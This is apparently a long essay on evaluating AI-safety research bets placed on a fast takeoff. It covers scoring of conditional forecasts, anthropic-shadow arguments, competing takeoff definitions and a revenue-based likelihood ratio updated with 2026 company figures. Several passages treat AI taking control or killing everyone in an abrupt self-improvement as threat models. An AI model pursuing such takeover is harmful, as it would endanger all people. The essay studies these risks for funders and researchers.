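As evidence arrives, a judge can compare the bettor's original probability for the scenario with informed people's later estimates. If the estimates fall for nearly every bet a person makes, that person is probably starting too high, though a single fall doesn't prove that the original number was wrong.

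The work may have value even if the scenario never comes. The running example assumed it had none, which simplified the arithmetic, but this is rarely exactly true. If the fast-takeoff project would also raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.05 percentage points under slow takeoff, its expected value rises from 0.002 to 0.00245. Side effects can also be harmful, as when a theory mostly helps people build more powerful AI. Yudkowsky has said that MIRI chose some formal problems partly to train people in subjects where they could recognise a wrong answer. A judge can look for that benefit now by checking what those people went on to do.

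A judge can also ask what else the money could have funded. Work on present-day systems produces results within a year or two, while a bet on a distant scenario has costs but no visible benefits until the scenario arrives. A judge who compares the two before then will favour the quick project even if the slow one has a higher expected value. A fair comparison includes an estimate of what each project has yet to produce.

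Finally, evaluators can judge a bet by the project's intermediate results, such as proofs, software, failed attempts or trained researchers. Economists have a formal version of this approach called the surrogate index, which predicts a policy's long-run effects from its early ones. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, by Bernard, Lee and Wang, compares such predictions with the long-run results of nine randomised trials in development economics. Nobody can make the same comparison for AI safety, because no transition to superhuman AI has been completed to show which early results predict success. The link between a proof today and safety later therefore rests on argument alone.

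### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Some claims about an unresolved bet are conditional forecasts, which take the form "if this happens, that will follow". Suppose Dana says that if fast takeoff happens, there is a 30% chance that engineers will use agent foundations to control the system. A common way to score this forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If fast takeoff happens and engineers use agent foundations, Dana scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. If it happens and they don't, she scores 0.09.

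If fast takeoff doesn't happen, the forecast is void and Dana gets no score, just as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a match is cancelled.

The scorer throws out void forecasts because counting them as either "no" or "yes" would reward dishonest answers. Suppose Dana gives fast takeoff a 10% chance, and gives the theory a 30% chance of being used if fast takeoff happens. If void forecasts counted as "no", she would get her best expected score by answering 3%, the chance that the takeoff happens and the theory is used (0.1 × 0.3). If they counted as "yes", her best answer would be 93%, because the forecast would also come out true in the 90% of cases without a fast takeoff. Both answers mostly reflect how likely she thinks fast takeoff is. Her honest 30% gives the best expected score only if the scorer throws out the void forecasts.

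The drawback is that conditional forecasts about unlikely scenarios can seldom be scored. If each scenario has a 10% chance of happening, a scorer would need about 200 forecasts on unrelated scenarios to score 20 of them. Dana could be badly wrong about agent foundations for her whole career, and no one would be able to show it.

Premise 2 of the argument for leverage weighting is also hard to test, because the estimated effect of the work is the difference between two conditional forecasts, one for a fast takeoff after the work and one for a fast takeoff without it. The funder's decision rules out one of these conditions, so even if a fast takeoff happens, only one of the forecasts can be checked.

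People can get some practice on forecasts whose conditions arrive sooner, such as "If we fund this project, another research group will use its results within three years." The funder controls that condition, and the forecast can be settled quickly. If someone is badly calibrated on many forecasts like this, others have reason to distrust their 30% for a scenario that hasn't arrived. Good calibration is weaker evidence for trusting it, because predicting whether researchers will use a result is very different from predicting whether it will prevent a disaster.

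### Does near-term accuracy reveal who is right about extinction?

If people who forecast the near future well agreed about the distant risks, a funder could adopt their probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) tests this idea. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier questions. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with horizons ranging from a few years to the end of the century. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known.

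The institute compared each person's accuracy on those 38 with their estimates of long-term risks, including human extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

This is a fair reason not to settle arguments about long-term risk by people's short-term records. But 38 questions are few, and many of them concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. A person can do well on such questions by expecting things to continue as they are, which wouldn't help them foresee an abrupt change.

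Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

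How strongly these results favour the experts depends on how independent the four questions were. If they were fully independent, multiplying their probabilities would make the results about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast AI improved. Treated as one question with the average probabilities, they favour the experts by a factor of only about 2.5. The right factor is probably somewhere in between, and neither figure is much evidence about extinction. More of the questions resolve in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years tend to hold a particular view of the long-term risks.

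### Measurable progress and easy problems

Funders and researchers get no feedback from the decisive scenario until it arrives, so they rely on the intermediate results they can see. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that this has drawn most of the field towards easy problems. He compares it to the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because the light is better.

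His explanation works even if everyone is honest. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. One works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another area. The other works on debate and soon has some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress and his funders agree, so he stays. Nobody has measured whether his results matter for human survival, because that is far harder than checking that he has some.

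This filter could be strong. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 60% of those on hard problems leave because they have nothing to show, compared with 10% of those on easy problems. After three years, about 3 people remain on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones. About 92% of the field now works on easy problems, even though no one has changed their mind about which problems matter.

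Wentworth thinks the same filter operates inside AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race but also needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt the ideas of a safety researcher whose work can be read as permitting the race. He also describes newcomers who glimpse the hard part of a problem, don't see how to start, and switch to something easier without consciously deciding to.

He assumes that most alignment research is of this kind, and he accepts that under his selection model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His critics reasonably reply that people rarely solve a remote and complicated problem at the first attempt without feedback, so it can make sense to start with a smaller problem that gives feedback and work outwards. Theorists do this as well. Yudkowsky has said that MIRI deliberately looked "under some street lights", and a mathematician who discussed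 it with him thought this had helped to define several problems but not to find their solutions.

The warning is most useful for checking how a funder interprets intermediate results. Before the project starts, the funder can estimate how probable a given result would be if the work were going to help in the decisive scenario, and how probable it would be if the work were not going to help. If a competent person would produce a small working demonstration 90% of the time in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the demonstration should not change the funder's mind. A clear account of why an approach fails might have a ratio far from 1. By that test, the newcomer who gave up produced the more valuable result, provided that she wrote it down and somebody rewarded her for it.

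### Scoring by the odds of survival

Yudkowsky suggested a different measure in the same 2022 post that criticised comfortable assumptions. He believed humanity would almost certainly not survive the arrival of advanced AI. At such low odds, a project that doubled the chance of survival would still seem to move it from 0% to 0%, and people would lose heart. He proposed that they aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and measured dignity by the change in the log odds of survival. The post appeared on April Fool's Day, but *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* treats most of it as serious because he had been saying similar things for months.

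The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Moving from 1% to 2% multiplies the odds by about 2.02, and so does moving from 50% to about 67%.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
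|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 66.9% | 16.9 | 1.01 |

Raising a probability from 50% to 66.9% gets the same log-odds score as raising it from 1% to 2%, but it adds nearly 17 times as much expected value, because expected value rises in proportion to percentage points.

A good reason to score projects in log-odds is that the percentage points a project adds depend on when it comes in the sequence. Suppose the odds of survival start at 1 to 999 and ten projects each double them, bringing the chance of survival to just over 50%. The first project adds 0.1 percentage points and the last adds nearly 17, although the projects were equally good and any of them could have come last. The log-odds score gives each project one bit. Like Shapley values, it addresses the problem of order, at least when each project multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

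A funder choosing between projects with known effects today would rank them the same way by either measure, since whatever raises the chance of survival more also raises the log odds more. The rankings can differ when someone compares efforts made when survival seemed likely with efforts made when it seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky himself seems to rely on expected value for that comparison. He said he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because effort mattered more then.

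They can also differ when the effect of the work is uncertain, as it usually is for a research bet. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A safe project would raise it to 2%. A long shot has a 10% chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise does nothing. The long shot brings the overall chance to 5.9%, so its expected value is much higher. It also does better in log odds, gaining about 2.6 bits, if the overall chance is calculated before taking the logarithm. But someone who scores each possible result in bits and then averages gets 0.66 for the long shot and 1.01 for the safe project, and so chooses the worse project. Yudkowsky defined the unit on humanity's overall odds, which avoids this mistake, but anyone who scores projects scenario by scenario could easily make it.

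The larger difficulty is that the probabilities have to come from someone's opinion, because nobody can observe whether humanity's chance of survival was 1% or 2%, and humanity will survive or not only once. The score depends heavily on whose opinion the judge uses. If a project adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, a pessimist who starts from 1% gives it 1.01 bits, about 18 times the 0.06 bits given by someone who starts from 50%. Researchers who report their results in bits should therefore report the starting probability too, and a funder should be wary of an organisation that supplies both figures.

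One commenter on the reply defended the measure on different grounds, arguing that when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, people may still sense that one plan is more dignified than another. This sense may be more sensitive than their probability estimates. That could be true of some people, but it makes dignity another proxy, and no one has shown that it tracks the chance of survival any better than the small tangible results Wentworth worries about.

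### When failure leaves nobody to record it

One of the four states, "arrived, and the work did not help", may never be recorded, because only survivors can assess a scenario afterwards. If fast takeoff happens and the safety work fails to prevent everyone's death, nobody will be left to record the failure.

Survivors could misjudge a project because they see only the cases where humanity survived. Suppose that after a fast takeoff humanity would survive 18% of the time without the project and 20% of the time with it. Every survivor will see that researchers did the work and humanity survived, but in nine out of ten of those cases humanity would have survived anyway. Survivors still need to estimate what would have happened without the project, and they can't see the failures that would have given them reason to distrust a perfect record.

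*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) addresses a related question, whether survival so far is any evidence that a danger is small. It argues that historical records make the worst disasters look rarer than they are, because observers can't find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing. The paper is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions.

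In their simplest example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Among the histories that contain survivors, the share with an eruption is

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11, or about 9%.

The true chance of the event is 5.5 times as high as survivors would tend to estimate from their history. The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for an event that nobody could survive. If this is right, decades without an AI catastrophe should not reassure anyone.

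Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the calculation leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors will tend to have seen fewer eruptions than the real rate would suggest, but surviving for a long time is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

For example, suppose 11 periods have passed with one eruption, which humanity survived. If the chance of an eruption is 1/11 per period, this record has a probability of about 3.9%. If the chance is 1/2, the probability is about 0.05%. So the record is about 72 times as probable under 1/11, the observed rate. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption multiplies both probabilities, so it doesn't affect their ratio.

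Thomas adds a thought experiment about a Martian who has watched the Earth throughout. The Martian would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she could have observed any history, and she can treat a long quiet record as a sign of safety. A person on Earth who knows the same history has the same evidence about eruptions, even though that person could not have lived to see a different history.

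Toby Crisford had reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using an example of Russian roulette with two guns. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Surviving is evidence that the player picked the safer gun, because players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000. Crisford could make the original argument work only by assuming that people should reason as if they were a random sample of those alive at the same stage of their planet's history, which he considered an arbitrary choice. A commenter defended the anthropic shadow at length in the comments but later withdrew the defence.

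The critics seem to have the stronger argument, but the question isn't completely settled. Thomas admits that his case depends on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Rose (2024) opened a forum discussion of the paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, in which Lukas Finnveden showed that one standard theory of reasoning about one's own existence gives slightly different answers when there are several inhabited planets. The economist Philip Trammell replied that this difference comes from another puzzle, the doomsday argument, in which people infer from how early they are in human history that humanity will end soon. Finnveden accepted most of this and doubted that any real shadow would be large.

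Survival is therefore fair evidence about dangers that humanity has faced, but fast takeoff isn't one of them yet. Every quiet year lowers the chance of a scenario that could have arrived in that year, but it provides no evidence about whether people would survive the scenario or whether any research would help them to. The Martian would lack that evidence too, because there have been no trials.

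Thomas also gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet. That none of them has died of a heart attack tells him almost nothing about the diet. He would have learned a lot if he had chosen the ten at random when they were young and all of them had lived to 100. A funder can follow the better design by listing its research bets when it makes them and later scoring every bet on the list, including the forgotten ones. This removes ordinary survivorship bias, in which people remember the projects that lasted. It can't correct for the worst outcomes, which leave nobody to read the list, so the ex ante score is the only one anyone can give for those.

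## What fast-takeoff bets assumed and which assumptions can be checked

No takeoff has happened yet, but people who bet on a fast one also made assumptions about the years before it, and some of those years have now passed. A judge checking these assumptions has to know which kind of fast takeoff the bettor meant, because the proposed versions last from a few hours to a couple of years.

### What people meant by fast takeoff

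In 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist who expected AI to develop gradually. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would improve abruptly, over weeks or hours, until it was far smarter than anything else. He thought it could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). Hanson thought intelligence had many messy parts and that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading. According to Astral Codex Ten, this probably made Hanson's position less relevant, and Christiano took over as the main defender of gradual takeoff.

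In 2018 Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in T years requires annual growth of 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Time to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
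| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose growth in successive years is 3%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and then 100%. Output multiplies by about 2.6 over the four years before the final one (1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5), so takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 5%, 8% and then 100%, output rises by only about 20% over those four years, and takeoff is fast. In the slow case, people have several years of obvious upheaval in which to react before the final year. Christiano expected slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI, enough for perhaps 50% annual growth, would probably come years before incredibly powerful AI.

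Yudkowsky rejected this way of describing the disagreement. In his debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. He would accept the test if an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling, and in that case he was sure that no four-year doubling would come first.

One of his two main reasons was that institutions limit how much a new technology changes the economy. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes far longer than design. Good software for self-driving cars is worth little if officials won't allow the cars on the road. AI could therefore become very capable and still have little effect on economic output until it could get around these institutions.

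Yudkowsky's other reason is that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano answered that AI developers are selecting for usefulness, which evolution was not, so the usefulness of AI should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still produced a small change that added a huge range of abilities at once, and that developers might find a similar one before weaker AI had time to spread through the economy.

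Christiano's test is precise but hard to use for scoring bets, because a fast takeoff fails it only at the end, and in Yudkowsky's scenario nobody survives to do the calculation. Astral Codex Ten notes that the test would work if someone could put a dollar value on what the AIs build after wiping out humanity.

Other definitions measure what AI can do, whether or not businesses use it. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* defines takeoff as the time between the first AI that could be transformatively useful and the first that is far better than people at nearly everything. A related definition uses the time between AI that triples the available research labour and AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete.

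In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He estimated that superintelligence would follow within another year. Davidson was arguing for a gradual takeoff, but if businesses took several years to adopt each new system, his forecast could come true and still count as fast by Christiano's test.

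In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, defended a much more abrupt version of fast takeoff that he calls "brain in a box in a basement". He expects superintelligence to come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI, not from large language models. Once that AI does anything impressive that language models can't, he thinks developers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

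### Five separate claims

These versions combine at least five claims, and a person can believe some and reject the rest. None has clear support yet, although world output has so far stayed on trend, as Yudkowsky predicted.

| Claim | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A small team is enough | Weakened | Large companies built the leading systems, but nobody has built Byrnes's kind of AI |
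| It takes little computing power | Weakened | Language models improved through huge increases in computing power, but another method might need less |
| Earlier AI has little economic effect | Weakened | AI has attracted enormous investment, but world output hasn't accelerated |
| AI crosses the human range quickly | Contradicted for language models | The crossing has taken years, not weeks |
| The last step to superintelligence is abrupt | Untested | AI helps with AI research, but it doesn't yet improve itself without people |

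### Small teams and little computing power

The main route to more capable AI has been expensive. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, according to *What just happened?*, and five technology companies now invest more than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Language models improve roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power that developers use well. Each equal improvement therefore costs several times as much as the last, which favours large companies.

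Byrnes can accept all of this because his forecast concerns a different method. He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that a small group could find. When critics say that someone would already have found such a profitable idea, he replies that people sometimes miss simple inventions for years, such as wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat and the original Bitcoin. He also thinks a group that understood the brain's basic method could quickly fill in the details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

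One critic answered that developers would get a weaker version of the new method first. It might need 1,000 times as much computing power as the brain to match a top expert, and only companies with large data centres could run it. Developers could also combine it with language models, which would make the change even more gradual. On this view, somebody will use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

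Another critic pointed out that evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so partial versions of the brain's method must work too. Someone replied by comparing copying the brain's method to copying a steam engine. Engineers improved the engine gradually over many years, but a piece-by-piece copy of a finished one may not run until the last piece is in place.

The steam-engine reply shows that a sudden success is possible, but not why a small team would get there first. If a method improves with more computing power, a company that already owns data centres would have a large advantage. A small team would need a method that barely depends on computing power, or would have to keep its discovery secret for a long time. That could still happen, so the record weakens these two claims without refuting them.

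A fast takeoff doesn't require either claim. One of the largest companies could use a very expensive cluster to build an AI that improves abruptly, and the takeoff would be just as sudden for everyone else.

### Economic effects before superintelligence

Yudkowsky pictured 5% growth until the end, which leaves little room for large economic effects from AI beforehand. World output fits this so far, but it would look much the same today if Christiano were right and AI were not yet powerful enough to speed up growth. Investment fits less well, since AI spending was already a large part of US economic growth in 2025. But companies invest partly in what they hope AI will do later, so their spending is weaker evidence about present AI than a rise in output would be. AI companies' revenue is also relevant evidence.

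Some people who expect a fast takeoff don't count the effects of language models as evidence about it. One of them argued that the relevant kind of AI doesn't exist yet, even in an early form, so the earnings of language models are just those of useful software. This position is consistent, and Byrnes's version needs something like it, but it means that no economic result from language models could count against the forecast. A judge scoring such a bet should check whether the bettor excluded language models before they became profitable or only afterwards.

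Some researchers think economic output is a poor measure because AI could take control before growth accelerates. A funder who mainly worries about humans losing control to AI should pay more attention to what AI systems can do than to how much businesses earn from them.

### Crossing the human range

Yudkowsky used to depict intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side. Many readers took this to mean that once AI reached a below-average person's level, it would pass the greatest scientists almost immediately. A commenter who had worked at MIRI recalled understanding the view this way, with AI going from almost no intellectual ability to being able to overpower humanity in days, weeks or a few months. He thought many predictions from people around MIRI made sense only on that reading.

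In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed this and called his original claim the most obvious example of how wrong Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been. A commenter objected that the original essay was about how much room there is above human intelligence, not how long AI would take to get from one level to the other. Shlegeris accepted the correction and apologised for being sloppy, but Yudkowsky told him he didn't need to take anything back, because the concession had been about the time from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein.

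Yudkowsky also defended part of his record. He said that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1. But five years is far longer than the weeks or hours discussed in 2008, and it is long enough for researchers to study several generations of nearly human-level systems.

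In board games, how quickly AI overtook humans depends on whether one times a single training run or the whole field. Between hours 15 and 40 of one run, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. It crossed the top of the human range in about a day, and by hour 40 it had used less than three times as much computing as by hour 15. But DeepMind had already done the research that made the run possible, and its strongest version used a larger network and a much longer run. Across the field, Go and chess programs took many years to cross the human range. A forecast of a fast crossing can therefore be right about one training run but wrong about the field.

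Language models surpass experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, so there is no single date on which AI crosses the human range. The older view assumed that AI would advance along a single scale.

Defenders of the original idea offer two explanations for why AI has crossed the human range slowly. One is that language models learn by imitating text. The internet contains plenty of ordinary human writing, so models quickly reached a roughly human level, but it contains much less outstanding reasoning. The other is that models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. A person improves much more from a thousand games of Go than a program does. If either explanation is right, AI that learns as efficiently as a person might still cross the range quickly.

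The imitation explanation implies that progress should slow near the human level. One critic saw no clear slowdown, since measured performance kept rising as developers used more computing power. The comparison with games is also weaker than it looks. A program can easily generate more games by playing itself, so researchers have had little reason to make programs learn from few of them, and the networks that play games are about 100 times smaller than language models. These objections weaken the explanations but don't rule them out. The claim has failed for the AI that people have built, but it remains untested for Byrnes's kind of AI.

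### The last step

The most important claim is that AI will eventually improve AI so quickly that the last step to superintelligence is abrupt. Davidson's report roughly calculated how this could happen. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. If a doubling is 100 times harder by the time AI can match a human researcher, it will take 4 million researcher-years. A company that could train such an AI could also run about 100 million copies of it, which would finish the doubling in 0.04 years, or about two weeks. Davidson's rounded answer was a month.

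The calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can work 5,000 times as fast as 20,000. They probably can't, because they also need computing power for experiments, and training runs take time however many researchers are waiting for the results. Economists describe such bottlenecks with a formula called a constant elasticity of substitution function. In a simplified version with equal weights,

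research speed = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is the amount of research labour and K the amount of computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. The number ρ measures how well one can replace the other, and a more negative ρ means a tighter bottleneck. If L rises to 5,000 while K stays at 1, the results are:

| ρ | Increase in research speed |
|---|---|
| 0 (in the limit) | 71 times |
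| −0.1 | 29 times |
| −0.5 | 3.9 times |

At −0.5, even unlimited labour would only quadruple the speed. Davidson used −0.5 in his full model, which also includes growing investment in chips, and still got a takeoff of a few years. Most changes to the model's other numbers move the date of the sudden acceleration but don't remove it, although the model's conservative settings do. The last step could therefore be abrupt or fairly gradual, depending on a number nobody has measured for AI research done mostly by AI.

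Adam Scholl, a commenter on LessWrong, argues that the record provides little evidence about the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, because it isn't possible yet. He understood the case for fast takeoff to depend on this process, with little or no human involvement. The case never required earlier AI to be useless. On this view, years of steady progress by human researchers are weak evidence about what happens once AI does the research.

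AI already helps with this research, for example by writing software. But the share of the work AI does is different from how much it speeds the work up.

If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes roughly 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. That is about 1.33 times as fast when f is 25%, twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. This simple formula leaves out the help AI gives with work that people lead and the time taken by the work AI leads. But it shows how a steady rise in AI's share could produce modest gains for years and then very large ones near the end. Those large gains depend on automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest to automate.

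To see whether this is happening, a judge would have to compare AI's share of the research with the speed of progress over several years. If the share rose a lot but progress kept its old pace, that would suggest a bottleneck, such as computing power.

The two sides are less clearly divided over whether to expect rapid self-improvement than they were in 2008. Christiano has long argued that self-improvement will increase continuously. *What just happened?* lists him among the safety researchers who now take seriously the idea of an imminent "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more chips. Ngo, who wrote the essay, doesn't expect one.

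### Has Christiano won?

In the same essay, Ngo writes that Christiano "has been vindicated" in arguing for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted. But in the discussion that followed Shlegeris's comment, a commenter pointed out that neither of the doublings in Christiano's test had happened, and that AI had made no discernible difference to world output. By that test, takeoff hadn't started, so there had been little chance to see whether it would be slow.

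Another participant thought takeoff had already begun in an unexpected form, with AI that fell short of full general intelligence but was speeding up programming and mathematics. Someone replied that Christiano had predicted an economy already transformed by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, and that the world clearly wasn't transformed yet. By this argument, anyone who believed that takeoff was under way, or that superintelligence was only a few years off, was describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. The person who replied believed neither.

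The arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose world output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, and someone expects it to double during 2029. For takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028, which would require growth of about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Few people who expect superintelligence by 2029 also expect that. By Christiano's test, most of them are predicting a fast takeoff, though many may think they believe in a slow one because AI has improved gradually so far.

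Ngo's verdict is fair as a comparison with the takeoff over weeks or hours discussed in 2008, at least for AI progress so far. It goes too far if it means Christiano has won the whole argument, because his own test is still unresolved. One commenter who found the smooth progress mildly surprising was willing to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would turn out false.

Another commenter reread part of the 2021 debate and gave Christiano a slight lead for expecting more investment before general AI and smoother progress in coding. Yudkowsky won their one explicit bet, on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter found the rest hard to score because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions, which makes his forecast harder to refute and gives a funder less reason to rely on it.

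How a research bet looks now depends on which of the five claims it needed. A plan for a small team to build the first superintelligence needed the first two, and it looks much worse now than it did in 2008. The case for working out the theory of alignment before nearly human-level systems exist relied partly on AI crossing the human range quickly. That case is somewhat weaker now, because researchers have had such systems to study for several years. Research on controlling an AI that improves abruptly at the end needs only the last claim, so it could still prove useful after a decade of gradual progress. The years language models took to cross the human range are therefore not a good reason to stop funding it.

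## How strongly the record so far counts against fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, weaker AI has little time to change the economy before superintelligence arrives. So the more AI earns without a takeoff, the less likely takeoff is to be fast. In 2023 Christiano turned this idea into a calculation that gives a likelihood ratio for any level of AI revenue. A funder can combine the ratio with a starting probability to decide whether to keep paying for work on fast takeoff.

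### Christiano's revenue calculation

Christiano started with how much each side expects AI to earn before it is powerful enough to double world output in a year. On the slow-takeoff view, general AI systems will by then be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year. On the fast-takeoff view they will be earning less, but it is unclear how much less, and Christiano guessed anything from $10 million a year, which he pictured as "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion.

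That range covers six factors of ten, and he gave each of them an equal share of fast takeoff's probability. On this assumption, a fast takeoff is as likely to begin when AI earns between $10 million and $100 million a year as when it earns between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Suppose revenue reaches $1 billion and nothing has happened. Two of the six factors have passed, so a believer in fast takeoff would have given AI only a 4/6 chance of getting this far first. A believer in slow takeoff would have been nearly certain of it. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (4/6), or 3 to 2 in favour of slow takeoff. In general,

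ratio in favour of slow takeoff = factors of ten in the whole range ÷ factors of ten still ahead.

Christiano was also willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, to be more generous to the other side. That is close to the size of the world economy today.

| AI revenue per year | Ratio if the range ends at $10 trillion | Ratio if it ends at $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
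| $10 billion | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| $100 billion | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| $1 trillion | 6.0 | 3.5 |

Christiano guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. He expected $10 billion two or three years later, or sooner.

### The latest revenue figures

Revenue from such systems is easiest to track for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Companies growing this quickly usually quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. The latest figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* come from the company's own disclosures before its stock-market listing.

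OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less solid. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* relies on unnamed people for the latest figure, although OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave nearly the same number for September in an interview.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion (company filing) | $10 billion (one unnamed source) |
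| Annualised revenue at the end of September | $71 billion (company disclosure) | Close to $50 billion (finance chief) |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion on October 31 (company disclosure) | $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) |

The latest figures add up to about $131 billion a year, which leaves 1.88 factors of ten before $10 trillion. The ratio is therefore 6 ÷ 1.88, or about 3.2 to 1 in favour of slow takeoff. If the range ends at $100 trillion, the ratio is 2.4 to 1. Someone who distrusts unnamed sources can use the September figures, which add up to about $121 billion and give 3.1 to 1.

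The third-quarter revenue in the table provides another check. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $17 billion for Anthropic, and *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times) reports $10 billion for OpenAI. Four quarters at the combined $27 billion would total $108 billion, which again gives a ratio of about 3.1 to 1. The total is approximate because, as The Straits Times warns, the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

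An error of $20 billion would make little difference, because the scale is logarithmic. In September, *Scoop* (Mills 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* traces the error to investors who had estimated OpenAI's August revenue at $40 billion using methods suited to Anthropic. When OpenAI told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they added the growth to that estimate. The mistaken total of $151 billion would have given a ratio of 3.3 to 1 instead of 3.2 to 1. Leaving out Google and every other seller matters somewhat more, but doubling the total to $262 billion would raise the ratio only to 3.8 to 1.

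Christiano thought cost might be a better measure than revenue, which depends on accounting questions such as whether a company sells AI to others or uses it internally. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of spending commitments due in the year after September 2026, about as much as its annualised revenue at that date, so a calculation based on costs would probably give a similar answer.

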